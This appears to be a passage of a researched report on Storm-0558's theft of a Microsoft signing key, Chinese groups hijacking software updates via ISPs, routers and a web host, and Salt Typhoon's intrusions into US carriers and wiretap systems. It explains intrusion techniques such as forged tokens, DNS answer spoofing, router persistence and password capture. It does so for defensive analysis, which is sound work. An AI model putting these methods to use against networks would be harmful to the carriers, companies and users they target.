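The Review Board found no evidence for the central part of this account. Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate, and admitted this to the Review Board in November. It told the public only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions about when it would issue a correction. Microsoft had argued that the errors were "not material". The Review Board disagreed, because the post had given customers the impression that Microsoft had found the cause and fixed it.

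Even after the correction, Microsoft's leading hypothesis was that staff had mistakenly let the key out of the secure signing system and that the hackers had found it through the engineer's account. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. The hackers were looking for identity information in 2021, and Microsoft knows of no other time that Storm-0558 entered its network besides that intrusion and the 2023 one. But the key had existed since 2016, and the hackers could have taken it during an intrusion that Microsoft never noticed.

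How Storm-0558 stole the key remains unknown. *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (The Hacker News, April 2025) quoted Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's head of security, on the methods "that we suspect the actor used". By June 2026 Microsoft had added no further findings to its post about the theft.

Because Microsoft does not know how the key was stolen, it cannot be sure that it has closed the gap or that the hackers took only one key. The Review Board left open the possibility that they had taken others. After Microsoft revoked the key, the hackers tried to make new tokens with it, failed, and fell back on phishing, which is some evidence that they had no other working key.

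### Could the key open more than email?

Ten days after Microsoft's disclosure, Wiz's *Compromised Microsoft Key* argued that the theft was more serious than Microsoft had suggested. Wiz's researchers matched the key's thumbprint, a short code that identifies it, to a certificate on Microsoft's public lists, then worked out which types of application relied on those lists.

By their analysis, the hackers could have forged logins to any application that accepted personal accounts through the newer version of Microsoft's login protocol. These included SharePoint, Teams, OneDrive and other companies' applications with a "login with Microsoft" button. Some applications for business accounts were also exposed if their developers had skipped the issuer check, as Microsoft's mail team had. Applications restricted to a single organisation's accounts were safe.

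Microsoft replied that it had "not observed those outcomes in the wild", according to CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach*. This does not contradict Wiz, whose claim was about what the hackers could have done. Wiz also thanked Microsoft's staff for helping to ensure its analysis was technically accurate. The Review Board later agreed that the key could have opened other applications, including some third-party ones.

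It is harder to establish whether the hackers used the key to enter anything other than Exchange Online. Microsoft told the Review Board it was confident that they had not, based on extensive log analysis and its tracking of the hackers. That is fairly strong evidence for Microsoft's own services, where it could search for the key's signature, but much weaker evidence for applications run by customers. Hackers can forge a token on their own computer, so Microsoft's login records would not show it, and Wiz found that most applications did not log which key had signed a token. A hacker who got into such an application before the key was revoked could also have created a separate way back in.

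The choice of victims suggests that the hackers did not use the key widely. They were after particular officials' correspondence, and each extra login increased the risk of discovery. However, a handful of forged logins to other companies' applications could easily have gone unnoticed.

### What Microsoft says it changed

Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. SecurityWeek reported that the company planned to move its signing keys into hardware security modules, devices that sign data without releasing the key. In September 2024, according to TechTarget, Microsoft said it had done this for both identity systems and that the keys now changed automatically. Microsoft's *Securing our future* repeated the claim in April 2025. By then, the company had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which keep data encrypted even while processing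 it. By November 2025, about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for Entra ID had moved too, according to Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*.

Microsoft has to publish its public keys, so anyone can save the list regularly and see how long each key stays on it, much as Wiz did with archived copies. The list does not show where Microsoft keeps the private keys, so customers have to rely on Microsoft's statements about the hardware that holds them.

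Storing the key in hardware would probably have prevented the theft if the key did leak from a computer's memory. Regular replacement is more reliable because it helps however the key is stolen. If Microsoft had changed its consumer keys every month, as the Review Board suggested, a key stolen in 2021 would have been useless long before 2023.

Microsoft also changed how its services check tokens. It added the missing issuer check to its library, where developers can test it. Its own applications have increasingly replaced custom code with a standard library, which checked 73% of Entra ID tokens in September 2024, 90% in April 2025 and more than 94% in November 2025. Nobody outside the company can verify those percentages. They are also shares of tokens, not applications, so a rarely used service with faulty code would hardly affect them. Microsoft reports "high coverage for critical tokens"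 in a project to check tokens against additional records, as Google does, but gives no number.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) said that three of the programme's objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. The accompanying announcement, *Securing our future* (2026), put the isolation of credentials between separate parts of Microsoft's systems at 98.7%, which should make it harder for a hacker to move between them. It gave no new figure for signing machines or token checks. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve its basic security. His remark carries some weight because he had criticised the company as a member of the Review Board, but it is an impression, not an audit. The Review Board had wanted CISA to check the major cloud companies'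 key and token protections every year and publish the results.

The change in logging is the easiest for customers to check. The Review Board said that Microsoft had charged extra for detailed security logs "until recently", and urged all cloud companies to include them at no cost. A customer on a standard licence can look in its own audit log for records of mailbox access. The customer still has to analyse those records, which the State Department needed three years of experience to do well.

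Microsoft is also publishing more of the flaws in its cloud. Providers often used to fix flaws without listing them publicly if customers did not need to do anything. Microsoft listed 53 such flaws between January and November 2025, though outsiders cannot tell how many, if any, it left out.

Microsoft now aims to keep security logs for its own investigations for at least two years. When the company discovered the forged tokens in June 2023, a two-year log would have covered only the last weeks of the 2021 intrusion, not the April crash. The Review Board recommended keeping records of access to a key for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. Two years of logs comes close to that standard only if Microsoft replaces its keys often.

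## Software updates hijacked through internet providers and web hosts, 2020–2026

Storm-0558 could read business email because Microsoft's mail service did not properly check who had signed a login token. Several other groups linked to China have exploited programs that update themselves without properly checking who made the update. Hackers who can interfere with the traffic between such a program and its update server can install malware without sending an email or needing the user to click anything.

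### How a program updates itself

To check for updates, a program typically looks up the numerical address of its update server in DNS, the internet's directory of names. It then requests from the server a short text file containing the latest version number and a link to the installer. If that version is newer than the installed one, the program downloads the installer and runs it.

An attacker on the path between the program and the server, called an adversary in the middle, can give a false answer at any of these points. Attackers can get onto that path by breaking into a carrier's routers, as Salt Typhoon did, or by announcing false internet routes that draw traffic through their own network.

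The Slovak security company ESET documented a 2024 attack involving a group it calls TheWizards. When the Chinese messaging program Tencent QQ looked up its update server, the hackers replied with the address of their own server, which offered a newer version and a link to an archive containing malware. The server's response included a checksum, a short code for detecting damaged files, but it gave no protection because the hackers could calculate it from their own file. QQ installed the update even though the signature field was empty.

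A program can help protect itself from hijacked updates by downloading them over an encrypted connection, which requires the server to present a certificate showing that it controls the domain name the program requested. It can also check the publisher's signature on the installer before running it.

| Method | What the hackers do | Does an encrypted connection stop it? | Does a signed update stop it? |
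|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned name lookup | Send a false address for the update server | Yes, because their server has no valid certificate for that name | Yes |
| Changed download | Replace the file as it crosses the network | Yes, because they cannot alter encrypted traffic unnoticed | Yes |
| Compromised router on the victim's premises | Do either of the above from inside the building | Yes | Yes |
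| Compromised update server | Send malware, or a link to it, from the real server | No, because the connection really does lead to that server | Yes, unless they also have the signing key |

The program must also stop the update when a check fails and confirm that the signature belongs to the right publisher. Cisco Talos found that malware in one hijacking kit carried the signature of a software company in Chengdu. A program that accepted any signed file might have run that malware.

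A false answer looks the same to the victim whether it came from an office router or the internet provider, so investigators have rarely been able to establish that hackers broke into a provider.

### StormBamboo and the internet provider

In mid-2023 the security firm Volexity responded to several intrusions that had infected Macs and Windows computers with malware. It linked the malware to StormBamboo, a group that ESET calls Evasive Panda. Volexity struggled at first to work out how the malware had arrived. At one organisation, it found that lookups for certain update servers were returning the address of a server in Hong Kong.

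Volexity first suspected the organisation's firewall, because in an earlier case a possibly related group had put a program called CATCHDNS on a victim's firewall to forge DNS answers. This time, the false answers came from the network of the organisation's internet provider. Volexity alerted the provider, which examined its main routing equipment. The false answers stopped immediately as the provider restarted some devices and took others offline.

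Volexity's August 2024 report is the best public evidence that hackers have hijacked software updates from inside an internet provider. The tampering with DNS answers stopped when the provider restarted equipment, which would be hard to explain if the fault had been in the victim's own network. But the provider, which Volexity did not name, never identified the device responsible, and Volexity could not confirm what the hackers had used to change the answers. The restart may have erased the evidence if it existed only in a device's memory.

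TechSpot reported that the hackers could change DNS answers even for people who used Google's or Cloudflare's DNS service instead of their internet provider's. Volexity's chief executive, Steven Adair, said the hackers had broken into "network infrastructure for Internet traffic", not the provider's DNS servers. This let them change those answers in transit.

Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, IMDA, recommended DNSSEC, a system that adds signatures to DNS answers. This would help only if the victim's own computer or network checked the signatures. If Google's DNS service checked them instead, hackers between Google and the victim could still change the answer.

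One of the hijacked programs was the media player 5KPlayer, which checks for a new version of its video-downloading component each time it starts. StormBamboo sent it a false update notice, then a copy of the component with malicious code added. That code downloaded a file that looked like an image but contained malware, either MACMA on a Mac or POCOSTICK on Windows.

On one Mac, the hackers then installed a Chrome extension that copied the browser's cookies to a Google Drive account. Some cookies keep a user logged in to a website, so the hackers could probably have opened the victim's webmail without a password.

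Nobody knows whether StormBamboo got into other providers, and it would be hard to tell from outside, according to a comment in TechRepublic's *StormBamboo Compromises ISP to Spread Malware via Updates*.

### Where other groups intercepted the traffic

The Russian security company Kaspersky and ESET have described similar hijackings with weaker or no evidence of a break-in at a provider.

| Group | Some of the programs hijacked | Where the hackers intercepted traffic | Break-in at a provider |
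|---|---|---|---|
| LuoYu | PPTV (video) | Somewhere on the path through China Telecom's network | One of three hypotheses |
| Evasive Panda, in ESET's 2023 case | Chinese software used by an international charity | Unknown | One hypothesis; shown later in Volexity's separate case |
| Blackwood | Tencent QQ, WPS Office, Sogou Pinyin | Possibly a router or gateway in the victim's network | Not ESET's explanation |
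| TheWizards | Tencent QQ, Sogou Pinyin | A computer in the victim's network | No; ESET found the tool that did it |
| PlushDaemon | Sogou Pinyin and other Chinese programs | A router or similar device that the victim used | No evidence of one |

Kaspersky's *WinDealer dealing on the side*, from June 2022, describes how LuoYu on rare occasions delivered malware called WinDealer through a link that normally led to a harmless PPTV installer. Kaspersky had discovered this method in 2020. WinDealer sent its messages to IP addresses chosen at random from two blocks belonging to China Telecom. Another version was designed to receive replies from a web address that could not exist because it was missing a dot.

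Kaspersky thought it very unlikely that the hackers controlled all 48,000 possible addresses. The two address blocks it lists actually contain about 393,000, which makes such control even less likely. The hackers did not need to control the addresses if they could read the messages in transit and send back their own replies.

Kaspersky called this a man-on-the-side attack, in which the attacker sees a request and tries to answer it before the real server does. The attacker can fail most of the time and still be likely to succeed eventually, because update programs send requests so often. If each attempt had a hypothetical 5% chance of success and a program checked for updates once a day, the chance of at least one success in 60 days would be about 95%.

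Kaspersky inferred that LuoYu could intercept and insert traffic, and it is hard to see how else the malware could have worked. How LuoYu got this ability is much less certain. Kaspersky suggested that the group might have broken into routers, used unknown signals intelligence methods, or had access, legitimate or not, to police monitoring tools at the internet provider. Most of the victims were in China, where a group working for the Chinese state might not have needed to hack a carrier, so the case is poor evidence that LuoYu could do the same abroad.

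ESET found that Evasive Panda had sent malicious updates to an international charity in China, but it could not tell whether the group had compromised the software's suppliers or intercepted the traffic, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers compromised an ISP to deliver malicious software updates*. ESET researcher Facundo Muñoz said that interception would have required tampering with routers or gateways and access to the internet provider's infrastructure, according to B2B Cyber Security. Volexity later said that its own case confirmed ESET's theory. That case shows that the group could hijack updates by interception, which makes interception likelier in the charity's case but does not prove it.

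The group's attacks continued into 2024. According to Kaspersky findings summarised by ThaiCERT (2025), Thailand's cyber response team, the hackers targeted victims in Turkey, China and India by forging responses to DNS lookups for Tencent's update servers and dictionary.com.

ESET found Blackwood's malware at Chinese and Japanese companies and on the computers of individuals in China, Japan and the United Kingdom, but it did not find the tool that delivered the malware. Muñoz could only speculate, based on his experience with other Chinese groups, that the hackers had put a program on vulnerable routers or gateways in the victims' networks.

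TheWizards' method is much better documented. The hackers first took over one computer in the victim's network by some other means and ran a tool called Spellbinder on it. Five times a second, Spellbinder sent the rest of the network a message identifying that computer as a router. Windows machines with IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, accepted the message and sent their traffic through the computer. The hackers then hijacked those machines' software updates to infect them too, a form of lateral movement.

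PlushDaemon hijacked software updates through a compromised network device, which it probably got into through a software flaw or a weak password. ESET reported in November 2025 that a program called EdgeStepper then forwarded every DNS query to the hackers' server, which gave a false answer if the query concerned a software update. ESET has seen PlushDaemon's malicious updates since 2019, with victims in the United States, New Zealand and several parts of Asia. It found EdgeStepper on VirusTotal, not on a victim's router. The program was built for a type of processor common in small routers, which is more consistent with ESET's account than with an attack on a large provider.

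### DKnife

In 2026 Cisco Talos described DKnife, a much more elaborate hacking kit for routers. Hackers had used it since at least 2019, and its control servers were still running in January 2026. It contained 185 prepared replies for hijacking updates to Android apps, mostly popular Chinese services such as news, shopping and taxi apps. It could also replace Windows programs as people downloaded them, and it cut some antivirus products' connections.

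Besides infecting devices, DKnife reported to the hackers when someone used the encrypted messaging app Signal, searched a map or checked train tickets. It could not read Signal messages this way, but a record of who uses Signal and when may interest spies for the same reasons that a carrier's call records do.

Cisco Talos had high confidence that the operators were linked to China, mainly because of Chinese comments in the configuration files and the malware that DKnife delivered. It also found that DKnife shared server settings and download paths with TheWizards' operation. ESET had already linked Dianke Network Security, a company in Sichuan, to TheWizards as a malware supplier. The word "dianke" appears in DKnife's file names and in one of its encryption keys, which suggests a link to the company but does not prove that it wrote the code.

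The kit was designed for routers and other edge devices, and its settings include the login method that many home and office routers use to connect to a provider. Cisco Talos obtained it from one of the hackers' servers, so the case does not show a break-in at an internet provider.

### The Notepad++ hijacking

Notepad++ is a free text editor popular with programmers. In 2025 hackers hijacked its updates through the company that hosted its website, Hostinger. The server they broke into held other customers' sites too. This is the main sequence of events:

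- **June 2025:** The intrusion began.
- **Late July:** Kaspersky saw the first malicious update.
- **2 September:** Hostinger updated the server during scheduled maintenance, and the hackers lost access to it. They still had login details for an internal service.
- **Mid-September to late October:** Malicious updates resumed after a gap of about six weeks.
- **2 December:** Hostinger had replaced the stolen login details, a day after noticing suspicious activity.
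- **2 February 2026:** The developers disclosed that the hackers had come in through the hosting provider.

Hostinger wrote that the stolen login details "could have allowed" the hackers to keep redirecting update requests after September. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) suggests that they did, since most of the activity it describes took place after the maintenance that removed the hackers from the server.

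The hackers were very selective. Hostinger's logs showed that they had searched the server specifically for Notepad++'s domain, and the company found no sign that they had attacked other customers. Kaspersky saw attempts on about a dozen machines belonging to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia, a government body in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT service provider in Vietnam. An intruder might have been able to reach the IT provider's customers through its systems. Kaspersky can see only computers that run its products, so the hackers probably targeted more. In early December the researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of three affected organisations, all with interests in East Asia, according to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*.

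The hackers changed their servers and malware about once a month, so someone searching for traces of the July attack could easily have missed the one in October.

Rapid7's *The Chrysalis Backdoor* (2026) attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese espionage group active since 2009. On one infected computer, Rapid7 found a renamed Bitdefender program that loaded a malicious library, a technique the security firm Symantec had already linked to the group. Other hackers could have copied the technique from Symantec's research, and Kaspersky noted that Chinese-speaking groups commonly use similar methods. The victims fit the attribution better, since Rapid7 described Lotus Blossom as focused on Southeast Asia and, more recently, Central America.

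A signature check could have prevented this attack, but encryption could not have, because the update program's request went to the real Notepad++ website. Version 8.8.2 of Notepad++ had no Windows signing certificate, only a separate signature that users could check by hand. The developers signed the installer with a recognised certificate from version 8.8.7, but this did not protect automatic updates until the update program began verifying the signature in version 8.8.9, which Notepad++ (2025) released on 9 December.

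### What hackers can still hijack

Encrypted connections seem to work well against hackers who can intercept traffic. Kaspersky observed that LuoYu interfered only with unencrypted web traffic, which suggests that it could not break encryption. The examples from Volexity and ESET also involved unencrypted requests. Even a group inside an internet provider must therefore find a program that requests updates without encryption and does not check their signatures.

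Most of the programs known to have this weakness are Chinese consumer software, partly because the hackers wanted to spy on people who use it. Other software may be just as weak. The problem also matters to foreign companies with staff in China, since a single employee who types Chinese with Sogou Pinyin could be enough to let hackers into an office network. PlushDaemon's victims in 2025 included the Cambodian branch of a Japanese manufacturer.

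A VPN can protect an employee's traffic from a compromised local provider, but the company then has to trust the VPN. PlushDaemon has also compromised a South Korean VPN service.

Signed updates do not protect users who are tricked into installing malware themselves. In Volexity's earlier firewall case, the hackers altered web pages to show a pop-up telling visitors to update their browser. The pop-up offered a file from the hackers' server.

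Developer tools deserve particular attention because programmers' computers often hold source code and passwords for other systems. Notepad++ is the only widely used developer tool among the programs named in these cases, and copies older than version 8.8.9 still lack the new check. The investigators did not survey other editors and utilities, so it is unknown how many have the same weakness. A company can test its own tools on an isolated network by giving each update program an altered installer and checking whether the program runs it.

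## Salt Typhoon's intrusions into telecom carriers, 2019–2024

Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine American carriers. It stole call records in bulk, the content of some calls and texts, and information about court-ordered wiretaps.

### How the campaign came to light

The FBI began investigating in late spring 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On 25 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers tied to the Chinese government had broken into several American internet providers (Mendoza, 2024, *China-linked hackers target US internet providers*). In *FBI warns Chinese hacking campaign has expanded, reaching 80 countries*, which ran in the Daily Herald, the Washington Post says it published an earlier report in about August 2024.

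On 5 October the Journal added that the hackers might have reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. It named Verizon, AT&T and Lumen among the victims, according to SecurityWeek. Lumen was vulnerable even though it employs the researchers who exposed Volt Typhoon's KV network. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) wrote to the chief executives of all three companies on 10 October. The FBI and CISA confirmed that month that they were investigating, but did not describe what the hackers had stolen until November.

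Investigators have since revised the campaign's estimated start to an earlier date. In December 2024 officials thought it had lasted up to two years, Cybersecurity Dive reported. By August 2025 the FBI dated it to 2019 or earlier, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025), and Digital Watch's *FBI says China's Salt Typhoon breached millions of Americans' data* also gives 2019. A joint advisory published that month gives "at least 2021", perhaps because it covers hackers who only partly overlap with Salt Typhoon. If the campaign began in 2019, it went undetected for about five years, though intruders were not necessarily inside any one carrier for that long.

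### Getting into the routers and staying there

*Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide to Feed Global Espionage* (2025), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, is the fullest public account of the hackers' methods. It combines findings from several investigations, so the hackers may not have taken every step at every victim.

Salt Typhoon's hackers had "considerable success" exploiting publicly known flaws in routers, firewalls and VPN appliances. One flaw in Cisco's router software let them create an administrator account through the device's web page without logging in, and a second then gave them full control of the device. Another of the Cisco flaws dates from 2018. Defense One reported that manufacturers had issued fixes for flaws of that age, but many telecom companies never installed them.

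The agencies had not seen the hackers use any zero-days, whereas Volt Typhoon had exploited one in Versa Director. But the agencies also called the hackers' means of entry a "critical information gap", so they may have missed some. The hackers broke into devices regardless of who owned them, because even a router at a company that didn't interest them could give them a route into a carrier.

Once the hackers controlled a router, they set up ways to return. They added their own addresses to its access control list, which specifies the addresses that may connect to it. They also switched on extra remote-login services and created new accounts, so installing the missing fix would not have kept them out. On some Cisco models, they ran their tools in a small Linux environment that is separate from the router's main software and which few owners monitor closely.

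### Capturing administrators' logins

A carrier with thousands of routers usually checks its engineers' passwords on a central login server. When an engineer logs in to a router, the router sends the name and password to that server for approval. The hackers recorded these exchanges with the router's built-in traffic-capture function.

The router encrypts its exchanges with the login server using a secret that the two share. In at least one case, the router's settings file held this secret in a form that anyone can decode. The hackers could therefore have copied the file and the recorded traffic, then recovered the passwords on their own computers. They also changed some routers' settings to use a login server they controlled, which could collect passwords as engineers typed them.

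Intruders could easily log in to some devices because the username and password were both "cisco". Many also accepted remote management commands from anyone who supplied the well-known default passwords "public" or "private".

Stolen logins were especially useful where a carrier had given one account too much access. Anne Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber, said that one administrator account at a carrier had access to more than 100,000 routers. Silicon UK's *Ninth Telecoms Firm Hacked By China* gives the number as 10,000, but Cybersecurity Dive quotes Neuberger directly and CyberScoop also reports the higher figure. A commentator for the training organisation SANS said that a privileged account the hackers exploited had no multi-factor login, so a password alone was enough.

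### Copying traffic and moving on

The hackers recorded particular customers' traffic from the routers, sometimes with the built-in mirroring function. They also looked for the carriers' stored data, including subscriber records, network diagrams, device settings and lists of suppliers.

The intruders set up tunnels to take data out. A tunnel wraps one stream of traffic inside another, so the networks in between handle only the outer layer. Carriers constantly use tunnels for legitimate purposes, so an extra one is easy to overlook. The NSA, CISA and FBI were also concerned about peering links, the direct connections over which two networks exchange traffic. A carrier may place few limits on what it accepts from a peer, and a stolen file looks much like any other traffic.

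The hackers used private links between providers, or between a provider and its customer, to get into other networks. A customer's firewall would probably filter such a connection less strictly than one from an unknown address, for the same reason that APT10's victims trusted connections from their MSPs.

The hackers erased logs or switched logging off. They also broke into mail servers and administrators' computers to find out whether anyone had noticed them, much as APT10 appears to have done at HPE. In the one intrusion the advisory describes in detail, the hackers captured login traffic before the defenders stopped them.

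### Why routers are poorly watched

CISA wrote that the routers the hackers attacked "often lack visibility and are difficult to monitor". The security software that companies install on laptops and servers generally does not run on routers. A router keeps a log, but an intruder with administrator rights can delete it, leaving no record unless the carrier has sent copies elsewhere.

Carriers also monitor routers mainly to check that traffic is flowing, and a hijacked router can still deliver traffic normally. Suppose a link carries 100 gigabits per second and the hackers copy the traffic of one office that uses 50 megabits per second. The copy adds 0.05% to the load, which would be hard to distinguish from normal minute-to-minute variation. Recording only administrators' logins would add far less.

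Updating a router often means restarting it, which can interrupt service for everyone connected through it, so carriers have a reason to delay even important fixes. It can also be unclear who is responsible for a router. If the carrier owns the one at a customer's premises, the customer cannot inspect it, and the carrier has thousands of others to look after.

The agencies advised carriers to look for router intrusions by comparing each router's current settings with the last approved version, which would reveal an added account or address. They also suggested looking for logins from one router to another, since administrators rarely work that way. Both checks are fairly simple in principle, but a carrier has to run them across its whole network and know which changes its own engineers made.

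### How a lawful-intercept system works

A US law of 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), requires carriers to design their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered surveillance. Many other countries have similar laws. Designs vary, but the process typically has four stages:

| Stage | What happens | What an intruder could learn or do |
|---|---|---|
| Order | An agency sends the carrier a court order, often through an online portal | See which numbers the agency is investigating |
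| Selection | The carrier checks the order, then enters the number and an end date in an administration system | See all current targets at that carrier; with enough rights, add or remove one |
| Copying | Switches or routers duplicate the target's communications | See whose communications the equipment is copying, and possibly the communications themselves |
| Delivery | A separate system sends the copy to the agency; some orders cover only call details, others also the content | Read or listen to what the agency receives, unless the carrier has encrypted it |

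The list of wiretap targets may be worth more to a foreign intelligence service than the recordings, because it can reveal whether the FBI suspects one of the service's agents. The service could then warn the agent or use the tapped phone to feed the FBI false information. An agent whose number isn't on the list could still be under FBI surveillance through another carrier or by another method.

### What the hackers took from the wiretap systems

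On 13 November 2024 the FBI and CISA (2024) confirmed that hackers had stolen customer call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, and copied some information "subject to U.S. law enforcement requests pursuant to court orders". That wording could refer either to the orders and the names in them or to the data that carriers had collected in response.

At a briefing on 3 December, officials, most of them speaking anonymously, said the hackers had got into some carriers' portals for submitting court orders, and acknowledged that American intelligence agencies use the same portals for some foreign surveillance (Stars and Stripes, 2024). According to NBC Washington's *US officials urge Americans to use encrypted apps amid unprecedented cyberattack*, CALEA systems can contain classified orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which handles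 cases involving suspected foreign agents. A senior FBI official would not say whether the hackers had seen any classified material.

Neuberger said the next day that the government did not believe the hackers had compromised any classified communications, according to Fortune (2024). Her statement does not rule out the theft of a list of surveillance targets, which is not a communication. In August 2025 Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, told the Post that the hackers had extracted some law enforcement directives and could work out from them whom the United States suspected of spying. His statement is the clearest on-the-record evidence that the hackers learned about targets and did not just get near the systems.

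It is much less certain that the hackers ran wiretaps of their own. *FBI tells telecom firms to boost network security following massive Chinese hacking* (Klepper, 2024) reported that they obtained audio of calls and the text of messages. They could have done this by hijacking a wiretap system or by copying traffic elsewhere in the network, and none of these officials said which method they used. The officials said they thought the hackers wanted broad access to Americans' information, not only to the surveillance programmes.

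### How many people and organisations

Officials believe the hackers first used call records to identify each phone's owner, then spied on the calls and texts of owners who were government targets of interest, according to Tucker (2024), in *A massive Chinese campaign just gave Beijing unprecedented access to private texts*. This would explain why they took many people's records but intercepted the conversations of far fewer.

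| Measure | Figure | Who gave it, and when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| American carriers breached | At least 8 | Neuberger, 4 December 2024 | Fortune |
| American carriers breached | 9 | Neuberger, 27 December 2024 | Tucker |
| Countries affected | About 80 | FBI, 27 August 2025 | Defense One |
| American organisations hit | At least 200 | FBI and partner agencies, 27 August 2025 | Daily Herald |
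| Organisations the FBI notified | At least 600 | Leatherman, 27 August 2025 | Defense One |
| Americans whose data the hackers stole | Millions | Senior FBI officials, 2025 | Digital Watch |
| People whose phones the hackers spied on | Fewer than 100 | Neuberger, 27 December 2024 | Silicon UK |

The ninth carrier found the hackers only after the government had given companies a guide to searching for them. Carriers that searched less thoroughly may well have missed intrusions, so nine is a minimum. The 600 organisations are those whose systems the group had shown an interest in, and they probably include some that kept the hackers out.

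Most of the stolen call records belonged to people in and around Washington. The FBI did not plan to alert them, and officials left that decision to the carriers. AT&T said in December 2024 that it had met its obligations to notify people in the "relatively few instances" in which the hackers had affected an individual's information, according to Fortune (2024). That is hard to reconcile with the theft of millions of people's data unless AT&T was counting mainly people whose calls or texts the hackers had obtained.

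The count of fewer than 100 also dates from December 2024, when officials were still warning that they did not know the full scope of the campaign. Digital Watch later listed more than 100 current and former administration officials among the targets, though not every target was necessarily compromised. The hackers targeted the phones of Donald Trump, JD Vance and people associated with Kamala Harris's campaign, but Stars and Stripes reported confirmation only that they had intercepted the calls of at least one person affiliated with Trump's campaign. A senior FBI official described the operation as traditional espionage, not an attempt to sway the election.

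### Victims beyond the big carriers

SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) names Viasat, a satellite communications company, as a victim alongside AT&T, Verizon, Charter and Windstream. It does not say what the hackers did at Viasat. T-Mobile found its intruders early and largely avoided a wider breach.

The hackers also got into the network of a US state's Army National Guard, according to a Department of Homeland Security memo that became public in July 2025. Defense One reported that, according to the memo, they took configuration files between January and March 2024 associated with other government bodies and critical infrastructure, including at least two state government agencies. A configuration file can contain a network's layout, its access rules and sometimes passwords that a hacker can recover, so hackers often steal these files to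 prepare for another break-in. Leatherman warned that the hackers had collected such files to get back into devices, and added, "Just because it was secure six months ago does not mean it is now."

Salt Typhoon's other targets included hotels and transport companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI said that data from these companies, combined with data from carriers, could help Chinese intelligence follow people's communications and movements around the world. For example, a phone record might place an official in a foreign city, and a hotel booking could show where the official was staying and for how long.

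### Three companies and the Chinese state

On 17 January 2025 the United States sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, a cybersecurity company. In *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon and Hacker Associated with Treasury* (2025), the U.S. Treasury accused the company of "direct involvement" in Salt Typhoon. The Treasury also said the company had strong ties with the MSS, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Sanctions Chinese Entities for Telecoms, Treasury Hacks*.

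The August 2025 advisory linked the hacking to at least two more companies, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. It states that all three provide cyber products and services to Chinese intelligence, including several units of the PLA and the MSS. It does not explain how the issuing agencies connected the companies to the intrusions. The advisory has 23 signatories, which suggests that many governments found the classified evidence convincing, though some may have trusted their allies.

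Leatherman told the Post that the companies were allowed to choose their own targets, and blamed this for the excessive number of victims. If he is right, the state may have bought the results of some intrusions it never ordered. This arrangement would resemble the one Lin described among Chinese contractors.

The choice of victims strongly suggests espionage. Officials' call records and lists of wiretap targets are worth far more to an intelligence service than to most thieves. But Russia's intelligence services would want them too, so the case against China depends on evidence that the accusing governments have mostly not published.

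China has consistently denied involvement. In December 2024 Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, called the allegations "disinformation" and told the United States to stop its own cyberattacks on other countries. In September 2025, according to The Independent, he said the United States had not produced "conclusive and reliable evidence" of a link between Salt Typhoon and the Chinese government. The published evidence on the three companies is indeed thin. But an intelligence agency has good reasons not to reveal how it identified a hacker, so the lack of published proof is only weak evidence that the accusation is false.

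### Did wiretap laws create the weakness?

CALEA requires carriers to be able to copy a customer's communications on demand. The systems they maintain for this are also useful to anyone who breaks into them. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, made a broader criticism in 2024, arguing that American reliance on CALEA leaves sensitive information unencrypted and that China can steal it when the companies holding it are "inevitably hacked".

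The usual reply is that the hackers got in because carriers neglected basic security. Neuberger said that companies running critical infrastructure were still not doing the basics. The known entry points support this view. They were unrelated to wiretaps, and a carrier could have closed them by installing long-available patches, changing default passwords and splitting up an account that controlled 100,000 routers.

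The two arguments apply differently to each kind of stolen data. Carriers keep call records for billing and would have them even without CALEA. The Soft Cell hackers had already stolen such records from other carriers by breaking into ordinary servers and databases. Mandated access probably made little difference to the theft of call records, which affected by far the most people.

Whether CALEA contributed to the interception of calls and texts depends on how the hackers obtained them. A wiretap system would have made their work easier because it is designed to pick out one person's communications, but it was not essential. The MESSAGETAP malware read texts on the servers that routed them, and routers can mirror traffic whether or not the law requires wiretaps. It is also unclear whether carriers would have encrypted ordinary phone calls from end to end if CALEA had never passed. The law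 does not stop customers from encrypting their own calls with an app. At the December briefing, the FBI and CISA advised Americans to use encrypted messaging, although the FBI has historically opposed encryption that it cannot get past with a warrant.

The criticism of mandated access is strongest for information about surveillance targets, which carriers hold only because they carry out wiretaps. But the law only partly explains why this information was exposed. Courts ordered wiretaps before the law was passed in 1994, and carriers would need some record of those orders under any system. A carrier that keeps the record on a system reachable from the rest of its network has also made a bad decision of its own.

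The mandate probably helps explain how the hackers could learn whom the United States was watching, but it does not explain how they got in. Whether to keep it depends largely on whether Wyden was right to use the word "inevitably". If even a well-run carrier will eventually lose its data to a capable state, the only safe data is what the carrier doesn't have or can't read. The nine breached carriers are poor evidence about well-run ones, because at least some of them had skipped simple precautions. T-Mobile's experience suggests that a carrier that searches hard can at least limit the damage.

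In June 2022 a report commissioned by CISA warned the government that American phone networks had "major structural vulnerabilities", including in the old SS7 signalling system. CISA withheld the report until the privacy group EPIC obtained it through a lawsuit and published it in November 2026. Wyden said that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks.

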